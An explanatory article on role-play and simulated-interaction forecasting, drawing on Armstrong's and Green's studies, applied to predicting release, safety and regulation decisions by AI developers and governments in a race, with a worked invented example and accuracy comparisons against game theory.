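# Using role-play to forecast what AI developers and governments will do in a race

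## The forecasting problem: decisions that depend on what rivals do

Role-play forecasting is a way of predicting what the parties to a conflict will decide. People play the rival parties and interact until they reach a decision, which the forecaster uses as the prediction. J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School has studied the method since the mid-1970s, according to the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton. Businesses have also tried it, including Contact Energy, an electricity generator in New Zealand.

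In the late 1990s Contact's managers faced a market that nobody in the country had traded in before. *Chronology of New Zealand Electricity Reform* (2015), an official history from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), records that the government separated Contact from the dominant state generator in February 1996 and that a competitive wholesale market opened that October. Generators' offers and buyers' bids set the price, with no cap. On 1 April 1999 the government split the rest of the old generator into three more competitors: Genesis, Meridian and Mighty River Power. A generator gains from asking a high price if its rivals do the same, but if they ask less, buyers take their power first. So Contact's best offer depended on what the new companies would offer, and their offers depended on what they expected Contact to do.

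Contact had its executives play the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. Toby Stevenson, who ran Contact's electricity trading, said in an interview reported in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) that the executives ignored the result because the simulated behaviour clashed so badly with their beliefs about how the companies should and would behave. They then tried game theory, which did not help. Stevenson said the role-play had "already foretold the future", as Contact found out "to our cost".

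This is thin evidence. Green calls it an anecdote and doesn't say when the exercise took place, what the executives did in it, or what ignoring it cost. The executives may have undercut one another in the simulations, but Green's account does not confirm it. In the New Zealand Government's *New Electricity SOE Brings Cheaper Wholesale Power* (1999), a press release from that July, the responsible minister said that wholesale prices "fell dramatically" after the split. Richard Braddell reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that the split had hit spot prices hard, but that Contact was still well ahead of its share prospectus forecasts, which he thought conservative.

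### Why the replies are hard to foresee

Contact's difficulty is a general one. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, describes it as a chain. Party A proposes a change. To forecast the outcome, one must predict B's reaction, then A's reaction to that, then B's next move, and so on until the two settle or break off, with some uncertainty at every link. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a forecaster has a four-in-five chance of guessing each reply correctly. After four replies the chance of having the whole chain right is about two in five. (The forecast of the final decision may do better than that, since different chains can end in the same place.)

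Being one of the parties doesn't remove this difficulty. Green cites research in which decision makers gave too little thought to how their own choices would affect those of others. He also describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues, who gave identical briefing papers on a legal dispute to people playing lawyers for the two sides. Each group interpreted the papers in its own side's favor, and their estimates of a fair judgment diverged. Armstrong adds that experts are probably better at identifying what should happen than what will happen. The simulations contradicted the Contact executives' beliefs about both.

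Armstrong's example of failing to predict a rival's response is the Falkland Islands. In 1975 a consortium backed by the Argentine government tried to buy the British company that owned 43 per cent of the land there. The shareholders wanted to sell, but the British government stopped them. Armstrong argues that Britain failed to predict how Argentina's generals would respond to the blocked sale, and that the generals failed to predict how Britain would respond to their occupation of the islands. The first claim is weak, because the generals only took power in 1976. The second is a fair example of the problem, because Britain did fight for the islands and the occupation made sense only if it would not.

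He also retells a case from the Vietnam War. Senior American officers role-played the bombing of North Vietnam and found that limited bombing would fail and that not bombing at all would be better. The president and his advisers chose limited bombing, which failed. This case closely resembles the Contact story, and both call for caution because people are much more likely to remember and write up an exercise that was right and ignored than one that was wrong and rightly ignored. A collection of such stories therefore cannot show how often the method works.

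### The parties to an AI race and what they decide

An AI race has the same structure with more parties. The central ones are the developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The others are the governments of the countries where they work, the regulators those governments set up, and rival states with developers of their own. Most of the decisions worth forecasting are of five kinds, and each depends on how another party will respond.

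| Decision | Who decides | Whose replies matter |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model, release it with restrictions, delay it or withhold it | A developer | Rival developers, who may release first; regulators, who may step in |
| How much time and money to spend on safety | A developer | Rivals, who may use the same months to get ahead |
| Pause development | A developer, or a government that orders it | Competitors at home and abroad, who may stop too or carry on |
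| Regulate | A government or regulator | Developers, who may comply, lobby or relocate; other states, which may regulate less |
| Cooperate on safety or on limits | Developers or states | The partner, who may keep the agreement or break it |

The table is simpler than a real AI race, where neither the players nor their options are fully known in advance. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, say that which organisations will matter for the future of AI is an open research question, and that the number of candidates keeps growing. Players in their AI role-play game regulated products, data and talent, taxed or broke up technology companies, poached staff, spied on each other and bought access to a rival's intellectual property. Some invented new organisations during play. A generator in Contact's market chose mainly a price and a quantity, but a developer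 or a government can take an action that nobody had listed.

Describing a party as a "developer" or a "state" also hides disagreements inside it. A later version of the same game has eight players for four organisations. The United States and China each have a president and a defence chief, and Alphabet and Tencent each have a chief executive and a head of the AI lab. A company's release decision may depend on an argument between its chief executive and the head of its lab.

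### Race dynamics

Race dynamics are the pressure on each competitor to move faster, and to spend less on safety, because a rival may get there first.

Two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, each have a new model almost ready. Each can release its model now or spend three more months testing it for dangerous faults. If both test, they reach the market together with safer products. If Alder tests and Birch releases now, Birch has the market to itself for three months and signs up customers Alder was counting on.

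If Alder's managers expect Birch to release now, testing means falling behind. If they expect Birch to test, releasing now means a three-month lead. As long as they care more about the lead than the extra safety, they will release now whatever they expect Birch to do. Birch's managers reason the same way. Both companies release untested models and neither gets a lead, which is worse for both than if both had tested.

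The managers might instead fear an accident enough to prefer testing as long as the other company tests too, and skip it only to avoid being left behind. Each company's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do. Both will test if each trusts the other to test, and both will skip testing if neither does. Even a forecaster who knows exactly what Alder and Birch want may not know which will happen.

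Researchers have studied this tension with laboratory games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two participants play rival companies and choose each round whether to develop their technology safely or unsafely. A game lasts at least five rounds and ten on average, and whoever has made the most development steps by the end achieves "technological supremacy". *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a similar game, with a slower safe option and a faster unsafe one, and describes it as idealised and not a full model of a real AI company. Repeated rounds let a player respond to what the other did last time, which the story of Alder and Birch leaves out. But players can choose only between two speeds, so the games don't include a restricted release, which is often the decision a forecaster most wants to predict.

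### Four ways to forecast a rival's decision

Suppose that Alder wants to know whether Birch will release now. It could go about this in four ways.

The method that takes the least effort is unaided judgement, in which someone reads about the situation and picks the most likely outcome without a formal method. Organisations have long relied on expert opinion of this kind. Green cites a 1987 survey in which Armstrong and two co-authors asked 59 forecasting practitioners how their organisations predicted competitors' actions. Of those organisations, 85 per cent used expert opinion, 8 per cent used formal game theory and 7 per cent used role-playing.

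Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on the choices of others. The analyst writes down the players, each player's options, and the payoff of every outcome, which is how much it is worth to each player. The analyst then often looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player would gain by departing alone. The reasoning about Alder and Birch was informal game theory. The formal theory relies on strong assumptions. Green quotes the game theorist Martin Shubik, who says it assumes that players calculate accurately and with almost no effort, know their environment completely, perceive it perfectly, and have well-defined goals that stay the same. Shubik thought these assumptions might suit chess or a model of a market, but was much more doubtful that they suit a family quarrel or the bargaining over a treaty.

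Game theorists disagree about whether game theory can predict particular cases. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) contrasts two views. Robert Wilson of Stanford said that game theory gives no specific answer to any specific situation, while Dixit and Skeath write in their textbook that it can be used to foresee what interacting decision makers will do. If Wilson is right, Alder could use game theory to work out what to think about, but someone would still have to make the forecast by judgement.

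In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) gave that name to the familiar advice to put yourself in the other person's position. Alder's analyst imagines running Birch and asks what she would do. This may correct a one-sided view of Birch's aims, but it doesn't help her work through the chain of replies, because she still has to imagine Birch's move, Alder's answer and everything after that herself.

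In simulated interaction, one group plays Alder's managers and another plays Birch's, so no single person has to think through the whole sequence. The groups meet, bargain, threaten or break off talks until they reach a decision, which is the forecast. On the past conflicts that Green and Armstrong tested, this method was on average more accurate than the other three. "Role-playing" is a broader term, which Armstrong also uses for people who only imagine how they would act in a role or who act out their responses alone.

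The choice between game theory and simulated interaction depends partly on how much simplification a forecaster will accept. As Green puts it, a game theorist must assume that a conflict's complexity can be radically reduced without losing the power to predict it, while a role-play keeps complexity and emotion in. But the complexity in a role-play comes from the particular players and the briefing they are given. If the briefing gets Birch's aims wrong, the players may interact very realistically and still arrive at the wrong answer.

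### Training, exploring and forecasting

People run role-plays for at least three reasons: to prepare the players for decisions they may have to make, to find possibilities that nobody had considered, and to forecast which decision the real parties will reach. These purposes are easy to confuse because a single session might serve all three. But each has its own test, and passing one is not evidence that a role-play would pass the others.

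Role-play used for training succeeds if the players afterwards know or do something differently. Armstrong describes a role-play by Janis and Mann in which smokers played patients facing a doctor. The players reacted with real emotion and smoked less for a long time afterwards. This result is impressive, but the exercise did not predict anyone's decision. Armstrong counts it as evidence of face validity, which means roughly that the exercise looks and feels like the real thing. He distinguishes this from predictive validity, which requires a comparison with what happened. Role-play can be used for decades without a test of its predictive validity. Lawyers widely used it, but when Armstrong searched the literature, he found no evaluation of its accuracy in their profession.

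Avin and colleagues say their game is meant to train AI developers and policy professionals and to explore possible futures. After more than 30 events, they reported that most players wanted to play again and that the sessions had raised many topics, from espionage to international agreements, which is reasonable evidence that the game serves both purposes. They also write that role-plays have proved very useful for forecasting in other fields, and cite work by Green, Armstrong and Andreas Graefe. In the role-plays behind that record, players acted out one particular conflict and researchers compared their decision with the real one. In the AI game, by contrast, a facilitator decides what the players' actions lead to, sometimes using a random number generator or dice, and Avin and colleagues report no comparison between the game's outcomes and later events.

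Some design choices that help role-play explore scenarios can make it worse for forecasting. Avin and colleagues value role-play for reaching improbable, high-impact scenarios, and they speed up technological progress in the game, partly to make it more engaging and dramatic. Both choices make sense for exploration, because a scenario can be worth considering even if it has only about a 2% chance of happening. But a forecaster needs to know which decision players make most often over many sessions, and faster progress may change that decision by putting every player under more pressure than the real parties feel.

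The advice on when to use role-play depends on whether the purpose is exploration or forecasting. Avin and colleagues list five conditions that favour it. Three come from Edward Parson, who was asking what people can learn from a game, and one of these is that many complex organisations may have to work together. The other two, large changes and conflict between the parties, come from Armstrong, who was writing about forecasting. Armstrong also says that role-playing forecasts better when only a few parties interact, because a situation with many viewpoints is difficult to match, but Avin and colleagues leave this condition out. An AI race with many parties is therefore a good subject for exploration but, on Armstrong's account, harder to forecast with role-play.

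A simulation can also forecast accurately but fail as training. If Stevenson remembered correctly, Contact's simulations were right about the market, but the executives who had themselves played the rival managers went back to work with the same beliefs as before.

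## How a role-play session is run and turned into a forecast

Armstrong's 2001 protocol has eight steps. The forecaster defines the decision and the option list, writes a short description of the conflict, gives out the roles, lets each side prepare, lets the sides interact, has every player record the decision, codes the answers, and repeats the session about ten times. Experiments support a few of these steps, but most rest on Armstrong's own judgement. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), Armstrong admitted that researchers knew little about how best to run a role-play.

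Green followed much the same steps when he simulated a real pay dispute, which he called the Nurses Dispute. The nurses had gone on strike because management was offering them a much smaller rise than it had already given to intensive care nurses and junior doctors.

### Before the players arrive

The forecaster first chooses the decision to predict and lists the possible outcomes. Armstrong recommends showing players the list when feasible, because it makes the results easier to code. If the options aren't obvious, he would leave the choice open so that players can reach a decision the forecaster overlooked. He cites no experiment comparing the two approaches.

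Drawing up the list is harder in a live conflict than in a study of an old one, because a forecaster doesn't know the real outcome and so can't make sure the list includes it. Green acknowledges that most of the lists in his research were drawn up after the conflicts had ended, though the Nurses Dispute was an exception.

Armstrong recommends describing the conflict accurately and comprehensively in about a page, because players won't retain much more. The description should cover the parties and their goals, the history between them, their current positions and the issue in dispute. Its wording should be neutral, since emotionally charged words may bias the players. This is sensible advice, but again it is not a finding. Armstrong also suggests testing the text on people beforehand, and having colleagues write separate descriptions of the same conflict for different groups of players.

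Green wrote the Nurses Dispute description himself, with the cooperation of the principal negotiators on both sides. When he asked one of them how to improve it, the negotiator had no suggestions and thought it fair and accurate. Few forecasters will get such a good check, although this one came after the two sides had settled. Green also used a second version that disguised the people and organisations, because one potential player had objected to playing a real person and withdrawn. The two versions differed only in the names, so they could not show whether a different account of the dispute would have led to a different result.

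### Running the session

Players read their roles before they read the description. Armstrong bases this on Babcock and colleagues' experiment with the legal dispute, in which 47 pairs read their roles first, another 47 read the description first, and the two groups reached different outcomes. This is good evidence that the order matters, but weaker evidence that roles should come first, because the difference doesn't show which group was closer to real behaviour. The argument for putting roles first is that the real parties never see their dispute from a neutral position.

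Each side then meets alone to discuss how it will play. In Armstrong's own sessions, which lasted 80 minutes, players had 20 minutes to read and prepare. He usually put two people on each side. He thinks that preparation makes the play more realistic and that a partner helps players stay in their roles, but he cites no comparison with sessions run differently.

Next the sides interact, and this step has the best evidence behind it. Armstrong gave 48 pairs of people role descriptions, asked them to discuss two conflicts from the decision makers' point of view, and had them predict the outcome. Their predictions were almost identical to those of people who knew nothing about the roles. In these two conflicts, then, role-play did better because the players interacted, not because they had extra information. Green and Armstrong later found that novices who thought about the roles were right 33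 per cent of the time and experts 31 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for picking at random. Groups who acted the roles out were right 60 per cent of the time.

Armstrong tells players to improvise but stay in their roles, so that they explore different options. He says this advice rests on common sense and experience. He also says players should interact the way the real parties would, whether in a meeting or by exchanging messages. He doesn't think realism needs to be expensive. Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka found few differences between elaborate and simple role-plays of doctors with patients, and Armstrong would rather spend the money on more sessions.

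For the Nurses Dispute, Green recruited 110 people, mostly students (a later section covers who should play), and divided them into 22 groups, each with two managers, two union representatives and a mediator. The players wore name badges and introduced themselves in character, and the two sides then agreed on a time and place for their first meeting. Meanwhile, the mediators from all the groups met elsewhere to discuss mediation and how it might apply to the dispute.

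The managers and the union could call in a mediator at any time, and had to accept one if they had not agreed after 30 minutes. Green added this rule to copy the effect of an employment law that had just come into force at the time of the real dispute. He used no special props or technology, but he matched the real situation where it mattered by including a legal constraint that neither side could bargain away.

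### Recording and coding the decision

When play stops, each player writes down the decision separately, because two sides can leave the same meeting with different ideas of what they agreed. If a group runs out of time, each player writes down what they think would have happened if play had continued.

Answers of that second kind are weaker evidence because they are partly guesses. In the Nurses Dispute, 18 of the 22 groups matched the real agreement. Two of those 18, both with professional experience of such disputes, had not settled after an hour and a half. They chose the actual decision when Green asked what would have happened next. Without them the count is 16 out of 20, nearly the same proportion.

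If the answers need interpreting, Armstrong wants at least two coders who work independently and don't know the purpose of the study, as is standard research practice. Careful coding cannot make up for a badly written option. In a conflict over selling appliances through supermarkets, one of the options was "either A or B". Green first counted that answer as correct and later as half correct, and the game theorists' score fell from 31 to 23 per cent although their predictions had not changed. He also asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast. Most did not give full marks even to the correct option for the Nurses Dispute, which one rater found "wishy-washy".

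The last step is to repeat the whole session with new players. Armstrong thinks about ten sessions are enough, five on each of two descriptions of the situation, with more if the results vary a lot. He gives no calculation for this number. In an article for managers, he again says that ten will typically be enough. Using two descriptions shows the forecaster whether a change of wording changes the decisions. When a reviewer criticised Green for varying his procedures, Armstrong similarly replied that variation lets a researcher see whether the procedure affects the result.

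Each session counts as about one independent observation, because its players' forms describe the same negotiation and will mostly agree. If four people play in each of ten sessions, the forecaster collects forty forms but has only about ten independent observations.

### An invented example: Alder's release decision

In this invented example, Birch, one of the two developers from the previous section, has just released a new model. Alder has a similar model ready and must release it, release it with restrictions, or delay. An analyst at a third company wants to forecast Alder's choice.

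She first defines the options precisely. "Release" means that within 30 days anyone can buy access to the full model. "Release with restrictions" means that within 30 days Alder offers the model only to approved customers or with some abilities switched off. "Delay" means nobody outside Alder gets it within 30 days. Without the deadline, coders could disagree about whether a launch in six weeks was a release or a delay.

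She writes one description, and a colleague writes another without seeing hers. In each session two people play Alder's managers and two play Birch's. Rival developers don't usually meet to negotiate their launch dates, so she puts the two sides in separate rooms, where they exchange public announcements and price changes by computer. The session ends when Alder's players announce a decision. After ten sessions she has these results:

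| Alder's decision | First description | Second description | All sessions | 95% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 11% to 60% |
| Release with restrictions | 4 | 2 | 6 | 31% to 83% |
| Delay | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% to 40% |

Armstrong treats the share of sessions that end in an outcome as the probability of that outcome. If four sessions in five end in a strike, he predicts an 80 per cent chance of a strike. The analyst using this rule gives release a 30 per cent chance, release with restrictions 60 per cent and delay 10 per cent.

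She should report all three numbers, because a less common result may be the one that happens. Armstrong once helped negotiate a journal's royalties with its publisher and was confident of a deal, but the talks failed and the contract ended. When he later had people role-play the negotiation, they failed to agree in 42 per cent of sessions. Reporting only the more common result, an agreement, would have left out a 42 per cent chance of losing the contract, which was high enough to prepare for.

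The last column of the table shows how uncertain the percentages are after only ten sessions. It uses the Wilson interval, a standard formula that works reasonably well for small samples. If p is the observed share, n the number of sessions and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

If 6 of 10 sessions end in a restricted release, p is 0.6 and the formula gives 0.57 plus or minus 0.26, or about 31 to 83 per cent. The long-run share is the share of restricted releases the analyst would get if she could repeat the sessions forever. If she ran many batches of ten sessions and calculated an interval for each, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain that share.

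This range is so wide that Alder could be choosing a restricted release in a third of sessions or in four-fifths of them. Even the order of the top two options is uncertain. Nine sessions ended in either a full or a restricted release, and if the two were equally likely, one would still lead by 6 to 3 or more in about half of all batches of nine. An option that never came up in ten sessions can't be ruled out either, because its interval runs from 0 to 28 per cent.

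Restriction came up in 4 of 5 sessions under the first description and only 2 of 5 under the second, but this is very weak evidence that the wording changed the players' behaviour. When six restricted releases are divided between two sets of five sessions, 4 and 2 is the smallest uneven split possible. If the descriptions made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 52 per cent of the time.

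The gap is still a reason to run more sessions, as Armstrong advises. If the same proportions held over 20 sessions on each description, giving 16 against 8, chance would produce so large a gap only about 2 per cent of the time, and the analyst could be fairly sure that the descriptions mattered. She still would not know which description was more accurate, and averaging the two results to get 60 per cent would make sense only if she thought the descriptions equally good. She would have to compare the two texts, find the passages that made the difference, and check what they said about Alder.

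### Random error and shared error

The Wilson interval measures random error, the variation that comes from which players happen to meet and how their conversation goes. Running more sessions reduces it. If the long-run share is 60 per cent, the typical random error (the standard error) is about 15 percentage points after 10 sessions, 5 after 100 and 1.5 after 1,000.

Running more sessions doesn't correct an error that every session shares. Suppose that Alder's largest customer has threatened to leave unless it gets the full model this month, and that neither description mentions this because neither writer knew. Suppose too that players restrict the release in 60 per cent of sessions, but would do so in only 20 per cent if they knew about the threat. After 1,000 sessions, the analyst's interval would have narrowed to between 57 and 63 per cent. She would be much more confident in her forecast,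 but it would still be 40 points too high.

Having two people each write a description guards against part of this problem. If one writer uses a loaded phrase or omits a known fact, the other may not, and the results may differ. But if both writers work from the same news reports, they will make the same mistakes, and agreement between the two sets of sessions will look like confirmation. The option list, type of player and session rules can also cause shared errors. If Green had misread the employment law, he would have wrongly imposed the mediator on all 22 groups.

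Shared error is also more expensive to reduce. Green estimates that an experienced person may need a week, or 40 hours, to write a good description, and that a session with six student players costs about as much as one hour of an expert's time. One description and ten sessions would therefore take the equivalent of roughly 50 expert hours. Another ten sessions would add 10 hours, but a second description, researched from scratch, would add 40. The second writer could save most of that time by reusing the first writer's research, but would then probably repeat any factual errors in it. A forecaster with a limited budget will be tempted to run more sessions when a better description would help more.

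### Playing oneself or playing the real person

The forecaster can tell players to act as they themselves would in the role, or as they think the real person would. Armstrong did not know which instruction gives more accurate forecasts. He cites an experiment by Kipper and Har-Even on people's readiness to inflict pain, in which the two instructions led to substantially different behaviour.

A player can reasonably either act as herself or imitate the person who holds the role. A player who acts as herself brings her own reactions to being threatened or left behind, and doesn't need a theory of someone else's character. This should work well if most people in the role would do much the same thing, but it will work badly if the decision depends on an unusual person. If Alder's chief executive has promised for years never to release a model with a known fault, a player who ignores his record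 leaves out useful information.

A player who imitates him can use that record, but she may end up acting out his public image. She also has to keep asking what he would do, which is close to role thinking, and forecasts from role thinking were little better than chance. That result may not apply to live sessions, because the people in those studies never met an opponent, while an imitator would have to respond to what the other side did.

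Armstrong advises running some sessions each way and having less confidence in the forecast if the results differ. This is hard to do with ten sessions. The analyst already has two descriptions, so adding two instructions makes four combinations, with two or three sessions in each. She could compare the five sessions under one instruction with the five under the other, but that would be no more reliable than comparing her two descriptions, where a gap of 4 to 2 meant almost nothing. Even 20 sessions, ten under each instruction, would reveal only a very large difference.

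## How accurate the method was on past conflicts

The main evidence that simulated interaction can predict decisions comes from two studies by Kesten Green (2002 and 2005), which together cover eight real conflicts. On average, 62 per cent of the simulated interactions ended in the decision the real parties had reached. Game theorists were right 31 per cent of the time, and so were people using unaided judgement. Picking at random would have been right 28 per cent of the time.

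### How Green compared the methods

For each conflict, Green gave every forecaster the same description and list of options, whichever method they were using. Armstrong supplied three of the conflicts, and he and Green disguised most of the conflicts so that people couldn't rely on remembering what had happened. Most of the role-players and most of the people who used unaided judgement were students.

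Green found his game theorists by e-mailing 558 people, mostly members of the Game Theory Society. Only 21 sent back a usable forecast. They had a median of about six years' experience and reported spending nearly 40 minutes on each conflict. Green didn't pay them, but he told them he would publish their names, which gave them a reason to try. Of the 95 who wrote back to decline, 72 said they were too busy, six thought it was inappropriate to apply game theory to these problems, and four wanted more information. One who declined said that his work was to help a player act well, and that what would actually happen depended on the players' psychology.

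The 2005 study added three conflicts. Two commentaries on the first study had suggested that game theorists might do better on other kinds of conflict, so Green chose new cases of the kinds that game theorists had already tried to predict. Ten game theorists took part, eight of them from the first study. The table combines the two studies and shows the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

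| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists Protest: Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17% | 5% (60) | 6% (17) | 29% (14) |
| 55% Pay Plan: American football players demand 55% of club revenue | 25% | 13% (38) | 29% (17) | 60% (10) |
| Distribution Channel: an appliance maker wants supermarkets to sell its products | 33% | 15% (68) | 23% (13) | 75% (12) |
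| Telco Takeover: a telephone company tries to buy a smaller one, which resists | 25% | 29% (34) | 0% (7) | 40% (10) |
| Zenith Investment: a steel company's managers disagree about buying new plants | 33% | 35% (43) | 22% (18) | 59% (17) |
| Personal Grievance: an employee disputes the pay grade of her job | 25% | 35% (31) | 43% (7) | 60% (10) |
| Water Dispute: Iraq and Syria prepare for war over the Euphrates | 33% | 51% (35) | 75% (8) | 90% (10) |
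| Nurses Dispute: striking nurses want a bigger pay rise | 33% | 64% (45) | 50% (14) | 82% (22) |
| Average, each conflict counted equally | 28% | 31% (354) | 31% (101) | 62% (105) |

The table leaves out a sixth case from the 2002 study, about a drug called Panalba, because the opposing side took no part in the role-play. The game theorists beat the role-players only on this case, and leaving it out lowers the game theorists' average accuracy in that study from 37 to 28 per cent.

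Simulated interaction was the most accurate method on every conflict in the table, but its accuracy ranged from 29 per cent on the Artists Protest to 90 per cent on the Water Dispute. Someone forecasting a new conflict doesn't know in advance where in that range the method's accuracy will fall.

Few people would have predicted these results. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and conflict professionals how accurate each method would be, and told them guessing would score 28 per cent. The median estimates were 50 per cent for game theorists, 40 per cent for simulated interaction with novices, and 30 per cent for novices' unaided judgement.

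### Error reduction and the modal forecast

Green compares methods by how much of the error one of them removes. If c is the percentage accuracy of the comparison method and x is the percentage accuracy of simulated interaction, then

error reduction = 100 × ((100 − c) − (100 − x)) / (100 − c).

In the Distribution Channel case, the game theorists were wrong 77 per cent of the time and the role-players 25 per cent, so role-play removed 68 per cent of the game theorists' error (52 of 77 points). The reduction averaged 47 per cent over the eight conflicts and was smallest for the Artists Protest, at 24 per cent. The 47 per cent is a share of the game theorists' error, and it corresponds to the role-players being right 31 percentage points more often.

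A forecaster would normally run several sessions and use the modal forecast, the decision that the most sessions reached. Green found that the modal forecast was right for seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the Artists Protest, where it was close to the real decision. The game theorists' most common answer was right for three of the eight.

Combining sessions helps when the correct decision is the most likely result. If each session has a 60 per cent chance of reaching the real decision, and the rest split evenly between two wrong ones, the real decision will be the most common result in ten sessions, with no tie, about 86 per cent of the time. But combining reduces accuracy when most forecasters lean towards the same wrong answer. Only 5 per cent of the unaided judges were right about the Artists Protest, and asking a thousand more would have made the wrong answer look more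 certain.

The modal forecast can also hide how close the result was. In the Telco Takeover, only four of ten sessions reached the real decision. That made it the most common outcome, but the forecast might have been wrong if one or two of those sessions had gone differently.

The game theorists did little better than chance even when forecasts got credit for being close to right. Green had five people rate the usefulness of every option on a ten-point scale. The role-players' forecasts averaged 6.6 and the game theorists' 4.3, while options picked at random would have averaged 4.1.

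### What the interaction may add

Knowing about the roles and thinking hard about them isn't enough to forecast a conflict accurately. In the 2011 journal version of their role-thinking study, Green and Armstrong collected 101 forecasts from 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 107 from second-year students of organisational behaviour. The forecasts covered nine conflicts, and both groups' were little better than guesses.

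Experience of conflicts didn't help much either. Green also collected 96 unaided forecasts of the eight conflicts from experts, and about one in three was right. Experts did better with structured analogies, getting 45 per cent of 60 forecasts right. In this method, the forecaster lists similar past conflicts, rates how similar each one is, and uses their outcomes to choose an option. This makes sense, because analogies bring in evidence of what real people did, which thinking about a role does not. But the method needs comparable cases, and Armstrong considers analogies unhelpful for large changes and new situations, which is a serious drawback when forecasting an AI race.

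A mock-jury experiment by Kerr and colleagues, which Armstrong also describes, shows how discussion can change a result. About half of 117 mock jurors thought the defendant guilty before they deliberated. A forecaster who assumed that the initial majority would always win would have expected about half of the six-person juries to convict. None did. Of 12 juries that believed their verdict would really count, one convicted. So the mock juries predicted the "real" ones well, and the same people's opinions before the discussion predicted them badly. (Jurors are not rivals, of course, so this is only indirect evidence about conflicts.)

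Two of the commentaries that the *International Journal of Forecasting* published on Green's 2002 study offer explanations for its results. Hersh Shefrin argued that role-play captures human failings that standard game theory leaves out, such as narrow thinking and a dislike of losses. His example was an auction for one dollar in which the loser also has to pay his last bid. Once bids approach a dollar, each bidder would rather go slightly over than lose his whole bid. In one experiment at Harvard Business School, the bidding had reached $3.10 when the organisers stopped it. Two people role-playing the auction may well reproduce this overbidding, which an observer would miss by assuming that nobody pays more than a dollar for a dollar. However, Shefrin preferred a version of game theory that accounts for such biases.

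Wright (2002) thought that people have useful experience of everyday conflicts but don't see that it applies to a strike or a takeover until they are caught up in role-playing one. This account comes from a 2016 blog summary with almost the same title as his paper, *Game theory, game theorists, university students, role-playing and forecasting ability*. He suggested stopping a role-play shortly before the end and asking the players to predict both how it would finish and what the real parties did. If he is right, the players' forecasts should be much better than those of people who only read the description.

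That experiment would help fill a gap in the evidence, because simulated interaction differs from the other methods in three ways. The players meet an opponent, they make a decision instead of predicting one, and several people contribute to each result. The third difference probably doesn't explain much, because Green found no sign that collaboration made experts more accurate. The effects of the first two are harder to separate. The results fit the view that interaction helps, but part of the benefit may come from making a decision in a role.

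### The dispute over game theory

Two commentaries prompted Green's second study, one by Paul Goodwin and the other, *Predictive value and the usefulness of game theoretic models*, by Erev, Roth and colleagues (2002). The three new conflicts gave them some support. The game theorists were right 39 per cent of the time, up from 26 per cent on the earlier five conflicts. But most of the improvement came from the Water Dispute, which half of the unaided judges also got right, and none of the game theorists' seven forecasts for the Telco Takeover was correct. Forecasts from simulated interaction were right 63 per cent of the time on the new conflicts, almost the same as before.

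A more serious difficulty is that the game theorists may not have used much game theory. Green asked them how they had reached their forecasts, and five economics students who had studied game theory rated the answers from 0 to 10. The answers averaged 2.6 for evidence of knowing game theory and 2.2 for applying it. These ratings probably understate the game theorists' knowledge, because the answers were short and they had no reason to display it. Still, forecasts whose explanations showed more knowledge were right 48 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the rest. This difference favours game theory, but it could easily be due to chance.

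In the later paper, Green accepts that there is no evidence the game theorists built formal models, so one could say nobody had formally tested game theory itself. He wonders why experts wouldn't build models if models would help, but a proper model takes longer than 40 minutes to build. Green found that game theorists who spent more time or had more experience were no more accurate, but a week spent working out the parties' payoffs might help where an extra half hour didn't. His studies are good evidence that sending a game theorist a short description and asking for an opinion doesn't help, but much weaker evidence about game theory done thoroughly.

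*Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* reports a different objection from Gary Bolton, who argued that role-play depends on game theory because a designer needs to know some to set up the roles. This is loosely true, since someone has to decide who the parties are, what they want and what they can do, and a game theorist would begin in the same place. But the descriptions given to the game theorists in Green's studies already specified these things, and their forecasts were still no better than those of students who read the descriptions without role-playing.

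Armstrong defended the study by arguing that its design, if anything, favoured the game theorists. They had volunteered, could take as long as they liked, and had a professional interest in game theory doing well, while many of the role-players were students taking part in class. He also said he had repeatedly asked game theorists to suggest real conflicts for a test and that nobody had answered. Green (2002) replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* that the commentators' concerns "do not threaten the conclusion" that role-play is the better choice.

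Green is probably right for a practical forecaster, at least if the alternative is a quick opinion. How useful game theory is more widely remains an open question. In a later paper, Erev and colleagues point out that one well-chosen example can show that not every game quickly leads to equilibrium behaviour. But showing how often a theory comes close enough to be useful takes a broad sample, which a researcher doesn't get by picking eight conflicts because he could find information about them.

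### Known outcomes and a small sample

Green already knew how most of the conflicts had ended when he studied them. Disguising the names prevented forecasters from looking up the answer, but a writer who knows the outcome also knows which facts turned out to matter and may include more of them in the description. For the Telco Takeover, Green used two articles from before the end of the conflict and one from after it. Six of the eight option lists also date from after the conflicts ended, which made it easy to include the right answer.

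These advantages helped every method, since all the forecasters saw the same text and the same list. They therefore cast more doubt on the 62 per cent accuracy than on the gap between 62 and 31. An analyst working on a live conflict should expect to be right less often than Green's role-players, even if simulated interaction is still the best method she has.

The choice of conflicts could also have distorted the gap. Armstrong warns that researchers may pick cases because the outcome was surprising, and unaided judgement misses surprising outcomes. Green tested whether his selection was biased against the game theorists in this way by comparing the four conflicts they found easiest with the four they found hardest. Simulated interaction had 49 per cent less error than the game theorists on the easy conflicts and 45 per cent less on the hard ones. This is reassuring, but the test covered only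 conflicts he had already chosen, so it can't show how the methods would compare on ordinary disputes that nobody thought worth writing up.

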